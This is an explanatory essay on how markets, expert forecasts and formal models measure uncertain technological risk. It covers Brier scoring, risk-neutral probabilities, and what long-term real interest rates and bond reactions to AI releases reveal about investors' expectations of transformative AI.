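# Assessing uncertain technological risk with markets, expert judgement and formal models

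## What a price, a forecast and a model each say about risk

Assessing the risk of a technology means estimating how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. For an old technology, much of the work is counting. Insurers can predict fairly well what share of houses will burn next year because many houses have stood for many years and some have burned. Someone estimating the chance that a new technology will cause a disaster within ten years may have no past disasters to count, as with nuclear reactors in the 1950s and advanced artificial intelligence now. A short record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of disaster were 10% every year, ten years would still pass without one about 35% of the time.

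People who have to make decisions despite uncertainty use prices, expert judgement or formal models. Traders and insurers price contracts whose value depends on the outcome. Experts and forecasters state a probability. Engineers and analysts model a disaster as a combination of smaller events whose chances they think they can estimate. All three methods produce figures that look like percentages, but the figures measure different quantities and should not be compared as if they were the same.

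### Risk, frequency and belief

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They define risk as the full list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and object to the common shorthand "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing one person a year both give an expected one death a year, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives the product as an expected loss in euros per year. This is useful for comparing the costs of ordinary failures, but for disasters it hides how severe a single event could be, which matters most.

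Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. To give degrees of belief a common scale, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is a person's confidence that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower, and she can express the same confidence about a horse race or a reactor. According to Aven (2010), analysts who can imagine many similar cases usually assume that a true but unknown frequency exists, and use degrees of belief to express their uncertainty about its value. For a unique situation, they have only a degree of belief.

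In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguishes risk from uncertainty by contrasting two businesses. A champagne maker knows that some bottles will burst, and because the share is nearly constant, he treats the loss as a fixed cost, like labour. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works has no set of similar enough decisions from which to calculate his chance of being wrong. Knight calls the first situation "risk" and the second "uncertainty", and economists still call the second Knightian uncertainty. Analysts of technology mostly use "risk" in Kaplan and Garrick's wider sense, which covers both.

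The champagne maker has a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases. The difficulty is deciding which cases are comparable. Knight notes that one can always form a class of cases by being loose enough about similarity. Someone who wants a base rate for disasters from a new technology might count every industrial technology since 1800, or only those that could in principle have killed millions. The two counts would give very different answers, and nothing in the data would determine which to use.

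Knight and the risk analysts disagree less than they seem to. Knight calls it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct, while Kaplan and Garrick reply, in effect, that people need probability exactly when data are scarce. But Knight also grants that a person who faces a single decision turns his opinion into a fraction and acts on it just as he would act on known odds. His objection is that nobody can pool such estimates as an insurer pools houses, or check them against a class of similar cases. On that reading, a person can meaningfully believe there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, though the estimate is very hard to audit.

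Risk is even harder to assess when people disagree about what could happen at all. A fire insurer and a householder at least agree on what a fire is. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents from the 1970s, argued that its total risk could not be trusted because any list of accidents is finite and the possibilities are infinite. Kaplan and Garrick accept that such lists are finite. They propose adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability like any other, counting the absence of such accidents so far as evidence. They add that the alternatives to reactors also have unlisted dangers. This seems a fair answer for a technology with a long operating history. When a technology has operated for only a few years, the absence of surprises is much weaker evidence, and the analyst must still estimate the damage from a scenario nobody has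 described. Knight had allowed for the same problem in 1921, when he wrote of "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected" that one could hardly call them errors of judgement. Some analysts respond by declining to give a single probability.

### What comes out of each method

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain disaster happens by 2036, and a trader buys it for 7 cents. She may be buying because she thinks the disaster is likely, or because she owns property that it would ruin. She hasn't stated a probability, and outsiders see only the price at which she and a seller traded.

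An expert who answers the same question with "7%" states a belief directly, so nobody needs to strip out her financial motives. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) counts this as an advantage of surveys over markets, but warns that anchoring on earlier answers, inertia and concern for reputation can distort what respondents report.

A model produces a conclusion from premises. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a safety system fails during the decade at 1 in 10, the chance that its backup then fails at 1 in 5, and the chance that the failure reaches the public at 1 in 2. Multiplying these gives 1%. Engineers' fault trees are a more elaborate version of this calculation. The arithmetic is correct, but the 1% holds only if the premises do. If the backup turns out to share a power supply with the main system, it will fail nearly every time the main system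 fails, and the result rises to almost 5%. The analyst herself may not believe the 1% if she suspects that the model leaves something out.

### How to score a probability

One can check stated probabilities only over many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so a forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 20% happen about 20% of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what became the standard measure for grading probability forecasts. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

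Kolassa, a forecasting specialist, gives a worked example with 64 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The Brier score for the set is 0.199. Calibration is good in the middle of the range and poor at the ends, where two "impossible" events happened and one "certain" event did not. But calibration alone is not enough. Of the 64 events, 30 happened, so a forecaster who answered 47% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated. Her score would still have been worse, at 0.249, because she would not have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

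The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually believe. If events of some type happen with frequency p and the forecaster always says q, her average score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. But the score barely penalises large relative errors at the small probabilities that matter for disasters. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the truth is 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, yet the error adds only 0.000081 to her average score. Saying 50% when the truth is 59% adds a hundred times as much.

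The difficulty is worse with a single event. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance over a decade and another gives it 10%, the first gets the better score if the disaster doesn't happen. But both forecasters thought this outcome likely (99% and 90%), so it should shift an observer's odds between them by a factor of only 1.1. If the disaster does happen, the odds shift tenfold towards the forecaster who said 10%, yet the 1% forecast might still have been correct, since events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen. To reject a 1% forecast as too high at the conventional 5% significance level, a tester would need about 300 independent cases without a single occurrence, and nobody has that many cases of introducing a technology that might be catastrophic.

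### Why a price is not a belief

The price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens looks like a probability, and in finance the figure read from it is called the risk-neutral probability. It would equal the trader's belief about how likely the event is if she valued a dollar equally in every outcome, but people do not. Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015) point out in *Market-Based Probabilities*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that a household may pay a great deal to insure against a flood or the loss of a job even if it thinks either very unlikely, because it would be short of money at those times.

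In a model of risk-neutral pricing, the weight a market gives to an outcome is its believed probability multiplied by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives the risk-neutral probabilities. Suppose everyone believes that a crash has a 10% chance, and a dollar is worth three times as much in a crash as otherwise. The crash gets a weight of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and everything else gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the risk-neutral probability of a crash is 0.3 / 1.2, or 25%. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays $1 in a crash costs 25 cents, even though everyone believes the chance is 10%. For a boom, the price is below the believed probability. If traders give the boom a 10% chance and expect to be so rich in it that a dollar is worth half as much to them, a contract that pays $1 in a boom costs about 5 cents.

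Pushed to the limit, the formula gives an odd result. A dollar is worth nothing to its owner after human extinction, so the weight on extinction is zero whatever traders believe. (Long-term interest rates may carry some trace of such fears, since people who expect no future have less reason to save.)

Feldman and colleagues defend this mixture of probability and the value of money. They argue that a policymaker acts on behalf of households and should therefore give extra weight to futures in which households would be short of money, as prices already do. To the complaint that prices forecast worse than statistical models, they answer that accuracy is the wrong test for this purpose. Their defence is reasonable for someone choosing how high to build a dam, but someone who wants to know how likely a flood is must still work back from the price to the belief behind it. That requires an estimate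 of what a dollar is worth in a flood, which the price alone cannot supply.

Both groups of economists also report less trading on extreme outcomes. Feldman and colleagues extrapolate the far ends of their distributions, and concede that policymakers typically care most about this part. On Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange where people trade contracts on economic and other events, Diercks and colleagues find that contracts on extreme outcomes often have stale prices because they trade so rarely. Prices there also run only from 1 to 99 cents, so the price of a contract on a one-in-a-thousand event always implies a probability at least ten times too high.

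### From a probability by a date to a yearly rate

Estimates of the same danger often cover different periods. They can be compared by converting each to a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 20% chance of happening within ten years and assumes the hazard rate is the same every year. The chance of avoiding the disaster for all ten years is 80%, which equals the chance of avoiding it for one year raised to the tenth power. The tenth root of 0.8 is about 0.978, so the hazard rate is about 2.2% a year. On the same assumption, a probability P over T years gives a yearly rate of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

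Dividing 20% by ten would have given 2%, which is close enough for most purposes. The shortcut fails when the probability is large. A 90% probability over ten years means about 21% a year, but dividing by ten gives 9%. Converting to annual probabilities can also reverse the apparent ranking of two forecasts. A forecast of 5% over ten years works out at 0.51% a year, which is higher than the 0.42% a year for a forecast of 10% over 25 years.

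A constant annual risk is often a poor assumption for a young technology. A steady risk of 2.2% a year adds up to about 20% over a decade, but so does a risk that is zero for five years and then 4.4% a year. The two patterns call for different policies, because the delayed one leaves five years to prepare. After thirty years, the chance of disaster is 49% with the steady risk and about 67% with the delayed one.

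### Four questions for any method

Anyone comparing a price with a survey or a model can ask the same four questions about each: what information goes into it, who gains from being right, how anyone would find its errors, and which outcomes it cannot reflect.

Markets can in principle draw on the most information, since anyone with private knowledge can trade on it. In practice only traders directly influence the price, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that relatively few people trade the options they rely on. An expert panel can draw on whatever its members know, including things no one has written down. A model contains only what its builder put in, but a critic can read its premises and dispute them one at a time.

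A trader who is right makes money if the contract settles soon enough for her to wait for the payout. A survey respondent gains little beyond reputation, and may protect it by giving the answer that colleagues find sensible. Model-builders' incentives vary. Some work for the firm whose plant is under review, and readers should know which ones do.

Errors show up fastest on questions that resolve often. Contracts on next month's inflation settle next month, and forecasters who answered the same question are scored. A disaster that has never happened provides no such feedback, so people usually rely on those who have done well on other questions. Knight described this approach in 1921, writing that where no class of similar situations exists, one can form a class from the same person's past judgements. He added that the trust extends to a more or less defined field of prediction, and it is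 an open question whether skill at forecasting elections or inflation carries over to unprecedented catastrophe. Model-builders can test parts of a model, such as the estimate of how often a given valve sticks, but the calculation that combines the parts goes untested.

Each method also misses different outcomes. A market cannot price an outcome that would leave nobody able to collect a payout. An expert panel gives no probability for an event the organisers did not think to ask about. A model gives none for a scenario missing from its list, unless the analyst has added an "other" category and found some basis for its probability.

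## Long-term interest rates as a sign of expected AI growth or extinction

Although no contract can pay out after human extinction, fear of it can still raise interest rates, because people who expect no future save less and borrowers must then offer more to attract their money. In January 2023 three economists applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, added that people who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save. The prospect of an AI boom and the prospect of an AI catastrophe should therefore both raise long-term interest rates. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low at the time, so either traders thought such AI was decades away or they had badly misjudged it. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what traders can know.)

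The economists expanded the essay into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and released a new version in June 2026, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). The new version keeps the central argument, reports that medium-term real rates are higher in countries and periods with higher expected growth, and acknowledges that uncertainty about AI could push rates down.

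Transformative AI is AI that would affect the economy or human survival at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Chow and colleagues consider two cases: AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and AI that causes human extinction. Their argument relies on the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after expected inflation. Inflation-linked government bonds, such as US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose principal rises with consumer prices, provide at least a rough measure of this rate.

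### From saving to a formula

A person with a spare dollar can spend it now or lend it for a year at the real rate r. She values the repayment less if she is impatient, if she might be dead by then, or if she will be richer and need it less. The interest rate settles where lending and spending are equally attractive:

e^r × e^(−ρ) × e^(−h) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)] = 1

C₀ and C₁ are her consumption this year and next, and E means the average over possible futures. The term in brackets is how much an extra dollar is worth to her next year compared with now. If her consumption doubles and γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to her, and if γ is 2 it is worth a quarter as much. Now let the logarithm of consumption grow by an uncertain, normally distributed amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average then equals e^(−γμ + ½γ²σ²), and taking logarithms of the whole equation gives

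r ≈ ρ + h + γμ − ½γ²σ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Impatience: how much less people value consumption merely because it comes a year later |
| h | The hazard rate of extinction, per year |
| γ | Aversion to uneven consumption: how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer |
| μ | Mean yearly growth of the logarithm of consumption |
| σ | Volatility: the standard deviation of that growth |

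Chow and colleagues write the same equation in terms of 1/γ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, and include extinction risk in the rate of impatience. In their benchmark, γ is 1, ρ is 1%, and there is no uncertainty. Growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries had at the time, while growth of 30% gives 31%. An extinction hazard of 1% a year adds one percentage point to the real rate.

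### A bond that might be worthless

Few investors would expect 30% growth with certainty, and their doubt would lower the 31% interest rate more than proportionally. A lender cares most about the futures in which she will need the money. If she gives even odds to explosive growth, the price she will pay for a bond depends mostly on the possibility that it doesn't happen.

Suppose a bond pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in T years and has a yield of y when nobody expects transformative AI, so its price is e^(−yT). In the limiting case, investors come to assign a probability q to futures in which the payment is worth nothing to them, either because they are all dead or because AI has made everyone so rich that another dollar adds nothing. (Andrews and Farboodi treat both possibilities this way.) The price then falls to (1 − q)e^(−yT), so the yield rises by −ln(1 − q)/T.

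| Chance of extinction or extreme abundance before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 points | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 1.05 points | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 2.23 points | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 6.93 points | 2.31 points |

A 20% chance of losing everything over ten years is equivalent to a risk of about 2.2% a year, so lenders want about 2.2 percentage points more interest each year to compensate.

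These figures are upper limits for abundance. If AI raises growth to 30% only in the last five years of a 30-year bond, people will be about 3.5 times as rich at maturity as they would have been with 1% growth. If γ is 1, the bond's final payment is then worth 28% of its usual value. A 20% chance of that future adds about 0.5 percentage points to the yield, rather than 0.74.

Yields therefore give only a rough indication of how likely investors think transformative AI is. To infer a probability from a yield, an investor has to know what the yield would have been without AI, and economists don't know this to within a quarter of a percentage point. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, note that macroeconomic models always give a wide range of estimates for the underlying real rate, and that each estimate is highly uncertain. An error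 of one percentage point in the no-AI baseline could hide a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years, or a 26% chance within thirty. If the rest of the argument holds, a ten-year real yield of 2% or 3% is good evidence that bond investors aren't confident of an AI explosion this decade, but it can't show whether they put the chance at 2% or 8%.

### Do real rates rise with expected growth?

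In one of two tests of the growth half of the argument, Chow and colleagues compared inflation-linked yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada on the last trading day of each year with economic growth over the life of the bond, from 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before higher growth. The oldest series starts in 1985, so it covers only a few separate decades, and the yearly observations overlap heavily. The researchers call the pattern suggestive and list other changes over the same years, including ageing populations and longer retirements.

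Chow and colleagues' larger test used surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, who had stated the growth and inflation they expected over the next ten years. They used the inflation forecasts to convert nominal bond yields into real ones for countries that issue no inflation-linked debt, and also subtracted an estimate of default risk. On average, when expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real yield rose by about half a point, which corresponds to a γ of roughly 0.5.

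Earlier researchers often found a weak or even negative relationship between interest rates and growth. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how those researchers measured expected inflation, usually by extrapolating from past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have predicted US inflation of 3.7%, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Short-term rates also obscure the relationship, because a central bank that raises rates slows growth for a year or two, while over decades growth influences rates.

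This is reasonable evidence that the effect exists, but expected growth explains only a small part of the movement in real yields, between 1% and 10% of the variation in the comparisons of changes. The analysis also excludes observations in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, to keep out noise from crises. Applying the result to a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% means extrapolating far beyond the data. The 2023 paper was meant to include a test of cause and effect using patent announcements, but that section had not been written.

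The evidence on extinction comes from studies of how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues cite both studies as support for the mechanism, but acknowledge that changes in individual saving may not affect a national interest rate.

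### Why shares are harder to read

Chow and colleagues think a chip-maker's share price is a worse gauge of beliefs about AI than long-term interest rates. Extinction would make the shares worthless, so fear of it lowers their price, while hope of a boom may raise it, and an observer sees only the net effect. The profits from AI also might not reach shareholders, either because a government seizes the technology or because the developer has promised to give away profits above a ceiling, as OpenAI had at the time. And the company that succeeds may not be publicly listed.

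Faster growth may not raise share prices. A share is worth its future dividends discounted at the interest rate, and growth raises both the dividends and the rate. If dividends grow at the same rate g as consumption, and there is no uncertainty, a share that pays a dollar this year is worth about 1/(r − g). Substituting r = ρ + γg gives 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g), so faster growth lowers the price if γ is above 1 and raises it if γ is below 1. Macroeconomists often use values above 1, while finance researchers often use values below 1.

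Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, gives another reason for caution. Investors who fear that AI will take their livelihoods may buy AI shares as insurance, and this would make the shares expensive even if their buyers dread the outcome. (By Chen's own account, AI agents generated everything in the paper except its preface.)

### What could break the link

Uncertainty about growth can offset the effect of higher expected growth on interest rates. People who don't know whether AI will enrich or ruin them may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. If γ is 2, a rise in mean growth from 1% to 5% a year adds eight points to the real rate, but volatility of 20% a year subtracts eight points. Chow and colleagues accept that a shock which raises income in some futures and lowers it in others can move rates either way, but they defend their argument by pointing to the size of the growth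 they have in mind. With γ at 1, volatility would have to reach about 77% a year to cancel the effect of 30% growth.

Precautionary saving matters more for disasters that leave survivors, because a safe bond still pays out when people badly need the money. With γ at 2, a 1% yearly chance that consumption halves lowers the real rate by about three points, whereas the same chance of extinction raises it by one. Investors who considered both equally likely would therefore push yields down. Chow and colleagues restrict their claim to true extinction for this reason, which seriously limits the use of interest rates to measure catastrophic risk in general.

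A related difficulty is that interest rates may depend on who gets the gains. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has modelled an economy in which people differ in what they own. Growth in his model rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards people who hold risky assets, and that consumption may fall for the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds. By the formula, if ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and these savers expect their consumption to shrink by 2% a year, they will lend at −1%, whatever happens to the economy as a whole.

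Chow and colleagues had considered unequal economies in 2023 and found that the slope of the relationship between growth and interest rates stays the same in a benchmark case where people's individual income risks are unrelated to total output. That condition doesn't hold in Maresca's model, where AI raises output by replacing workers. Which account is closer to the truth depends on whether ordinary savers expect a share of the gains through taxes, pensions or wages, and we can't determine that from bond yields.

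Maresca had reached the opposite result a year earlier. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households will control AI labour in proportion to the wealth they hold when the technology arrives. Each household therefore wants to be as rich as possible on that date and will lend to its rivals only at a high interest rate. This pushes rates up, even though competition for wealth might be expected to increase saving and lower them. In his baseline, one-year interest rates reach 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Maresca writes, in a passage that Blockworks quotes, that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", but that range runs from zero to 16%, so it is little help in interpreting a yield of 3%.

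Growth may also not make extra money less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if AI keeps inventing goods people want, a rich person might value another dollar as much as a poor person does today. The same holds if people care only about consuming more than their neighbours. In either case, a boom would leave rates unchanged, though the prospect of extinction would still raise them.

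The argument that expected extinction raises long-term interest rates doesn't require people to spend their pensions. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years still has an 80% chance of needing her pension, so it would be foolish to spend it. In the limiting case, she keeps lending for 30 years in return for an extra 0.74 percentage points a year, which is a small adjustment. Many people doubt that anyone saves less because of extinction risk. But even if households ignore the risk altogether, professional investors could still move bond prices if enough of them believe in it and have the money to act.

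Acting on this is difficult, however. A trader who thinks long-term real yields are too low can borrow bonds, sell them, and buy them back more cheaply after yields rise. A rise of one percentage point cuts the price of a 30-year bond with a single final payment by about 26%, so she could profit before the AI arrives. But she can't know when other investors will change their minds. Meanwhile she pays to keep the position open, and a fall in yields could force her to close it. If extinction or abundance comes before other investors notice, any profit would be useless to her. These obstacles could keep yields too low for years, but they aren't evidence that the few people worried about AI are right and the rest of the bond market is wrong.

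Even a perfectly working bond market would not separate expected growth from expected extinction, because h and γμ both raise the rate. When γ is 1, an extra percentage point of yearly growth raises the yield as much as an extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk. This is an advantage for Chow and colleagues, who wanted to know when transformative AI would arrive, but it makes the yield almost useless for judging how dangerous that AI will be.

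### Real yields in 2026

Real yields have risen a good deal since the original essay. The American ten-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Halperin discussed the 30-year rate in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, when the rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still thought this was within the historical range and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations common in San Francisco. In his view, the yield counts against growth of 10% or 30% within the next decade or so, but growth of 5% would be hard to detect, even though it would also be astounding.

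Yields kept rising after the interview. At US Treasury auctions, investors bought new ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.438% in July, then more of the same bond at 2.653% in September and 2.903% on 19 November, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) on the German financial site Aktiencheck. The November yield was the highest at a ten-year TIPS auction since July 2002, when it was 3.099%. By 23 November the ten-year market yield had slipped to 2.78%, about a percentage point higher than a year before, and the 30-year yield was 3.19%, according to the same site's *US-Anleihen* (2026). The ten-year record is 4.41%, from January 2000.

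If AI alone had caused the past year's rise in the ten-year yield, the rise would imply, in the limiting case, roughly a 10% chance of extinction or extreme abundance within a decade. But the rise has several other possible causes.

Monetary policy is the most obvious explanation for the autumn rise in yields. Between 9 and 13 November the ten-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% while the inflation rate implied by bond prices hardly moved, and Aktiencheck's *US-Anleihen* (2026) of 17 November attributes the jump to expectations of tighter Federal Reserve policy. The Fed's policy rate was then at most 4%, barely above inflation of 3.7%, and the site's *US-Anleihen* (2026) of 19 November reports that nearly all its policymakers thought further increases necessary. This explanation works better for shorter bonds. If investors expect the Fed to hold short-term real rates two percentage points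 higher for three years, the ten-year yield should rise by about 0.6 points and the 30-year yield by only 0.2. The 30-year yield rose by more than 0.4 points between March and November, so something more lasting probably contributed too, perhaps only a higher premium for tying money up.

Government deficits could have a lasting effect on the underlying real rate, because a government that borrows heavily competes with everyone else for savings. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller, who warned that large deficits will push the rate up. Stephen Miran, then also a governor, argued that recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pushing that rate down.

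AI companies are also borrowing heavily. Halperin mentions a bond issue of about $27 billion by Meta and thinks that such demand for capital is probably already raising rates. Yields could rise in the same way if lenders expected neither explosive growth nor extinction but had many data centres to finance at once.

Ordinary optimism about growth could also raise real rates. Fed governor Michael Barr modestly raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity, and he argues that AI would increase investment and reduce saving. The survey evidence suggests that an extra two percentage points of expected growth would add one point to real yields, so yields could rise that much even if investors didn't expect transformative growth. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein 2026) compares the present with the American boom that began in the mid-1990s, when output per hour grew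 by 3.6% a year, rather than 1.7%, for about eight years. Klein concludes that real rates are now lower than they would be if a lasting boom of that kind were coming.

Others expect AI to lower rates. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, calls it "structurally disinflationary", meaning that it will cut costs and let the central bank keep rates lower. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the bond manager PIMCO thinks AI may increase precautionary saving and improve the outlook for government finances, both of which would hold yields down for some years. Christensen and Rudebusch studied how markets reacted to news on specific dates to find out why long-term rates have risen since 2020, and found that neither AI, deficits nor monetary policy accounted for most of the rise.

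The yield on TIPS may overstate the real interest rate. At the November auction, ten-year TIPS yielded 2.15 points less than ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds. That gap is a fair measure of expected inflation if investors find both equally convenient to hold. *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026) cites the view published on TIPSWatch, a site that tracks these auctions, that 2.15% is unrealistically low after a decade in which inflation averaged about 3.4%. If investors expected 3%, the real return on the ordinary bond would have been about 2%, and much of the difference between that and the TIPS yield would be extra yield for holding TIPS, which are harder to trade.

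All these explanations affect the baseline, and the baseline largely decides the answer. Applying the limiting case to the yields of 23 November gives very different probabilities for three plausible-looking assumptions:

| Real yield without transformative AI | Implied chance within 10 years | Implied chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 48% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 30% |
| 3% | None (the actual yield is lower) | 5.5% |

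## How bond and share prices react to news about a technology

Economists can infer little about AI from the level of bond yields unless they know what yields would have been without it. A sudden change is easier to interpret, because slow influences such as population ageing can't explain it. If yields jump just after a piece of AI news, the news may be the reason. Economists test for such links with event studies, which compare price changes around dated news with price changes at other times.

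### The Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, while the New York Stock Exchange was open. Sutter, in *The space shuttle and the stock market*, names the four main contractors that might have been at fault: Rockwell International, which built the shuttle and its engines; Lockheed, which managed ground support; Martin Marietta, which made the external fuel tank; and Morton Thiokol, which made the solid-fuel boosters. Thiokol's shares fell the most of the four that day. An official panel took months to trace the failure to a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in a well-known event study, *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, conclude that traders had seemingly singled out the right firm almost at once.

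Traders may have known less than this suggests. The blog post *efficient markets and challenger* (2016) points out that Thiokol relied more heavily on shuttle revenue than the other firms. If a firm has twice as much at stake, its share price should fall about twice as far even if nobody knows which part failed, so only a larger fall is evidence that traders had identified the cause. A random guess among the four firms would also have been right a quarter of the time.

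Even if traders did identify the cause, they did so after the explosion. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Order Books*, another blog post, Thiokol engineers had warned the night before the launch that cold would weaken the seal, and managers overrode them. If shareholders had known about the warning and believed it, the share price would already have been lower and would have fallen less on the day, so a large fall suggests that the accident surprised them.

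Share prices would give poor warning of such an accident even if investors were well informed. Suppose an accident would cut a contractor's value by 10%, and investors learn that its probability is 2% rather than 1%. The share price should then fall by 0.1%, which is far too little to notice among ordinary daily movements. After an accident, the full 10% loss would appear within hours, so prices can still be a good guide to which firm was responsible.

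### How an event study works

A researcher starts by dating the news, which can be difficult. For the release of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, Andrews and Farboodi use 30 January 2025, while Christensen and Rudebusch use 11 December 2024, citing Google's log of changes. Investors may also react late. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but the chip-maker Nvidia's record fall in value, which commentators blamed on R1, came a week later. News can also leak early. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

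News can leak early and investors can react late, which is a reason to measure the price change over a long window of days before and after the news. But a longer window also includes more random movement. Suppose a ten-year yield typically moves by 6 basis points a day in a random direction (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). Over 31 trading days the random moves add up to about 33 basis points, so a fall of 10 around a single release could easily be chance. Averaging the changes over 30 separate windows reduces the noise to about 6 basis points, and an average fall of 10 would then be weak evidence of a reaction.

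The researcher then needs comparison days to estimate what would have happened without the news. For a share, researchers usually subtract the return they would expect given the rest of the market. If a share that normally moves in line with the market falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%, its "abnormal" return is −3%. For a bond, they can subtract the average change in yield on other days.

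A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result as large as the one observed. For each year, Andrews and Farboodi randomly picked as many trading days as there were release dates (sixteen in 2025) and recalculated the change in yields around those days. They repeated this 5,000 times. If only 2% of the random sets show changes as extreme as the real ones, in either direction, chance is an unlikely explanation.

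This assumes that companies release models on effectively random days within a year. But a company may hurry out a model because a rival has just launched one, so Andrews and Farboodi also ran a test that keeps the real release dates and shifts the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. That test needs no assumption about release dates, but it requires yields to behave in much the same way throughout the period.

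Other news can distort the results of any test. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Averaging over many releases removes the effect of such coincidences only if releases don't regularly coincide with other events that move prices.

### Yields around 30 release dates

Andrews and Farboodi studied major AI releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2022 to December 2025. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they report that US Treasury yields fell on average by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is consistent with leaks. Yields on inflation-linked Treasury bonds (TIPS) also fell.

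Andrews and Farboodi separated good news about AI progress from bad by checking whether forecasters' median date for "general artificial intelligence" on the website Metaculus moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The table gives the chance of seeing yield changes at least as large as those observed if releases had no effect, after correcting for testing many bonds at once.

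| Releases | Random dates, 31-day window | Random dates, 61-day window | Shifted yields, 31-day window | Shifted yields, 61-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the 17 releases in the shorter window and much weaker elsewhere. The claim that the fall lasts six weeks relies on the longer window, where the result for all releases could easily be due to chance.

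To test the result, Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and drew their fake dates from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. They also left out, in turn, each possible set of one, two or three of the 17 releases. Yields still fell around the releases, although the fall was no longer statistically significant when some of the sets were left out.

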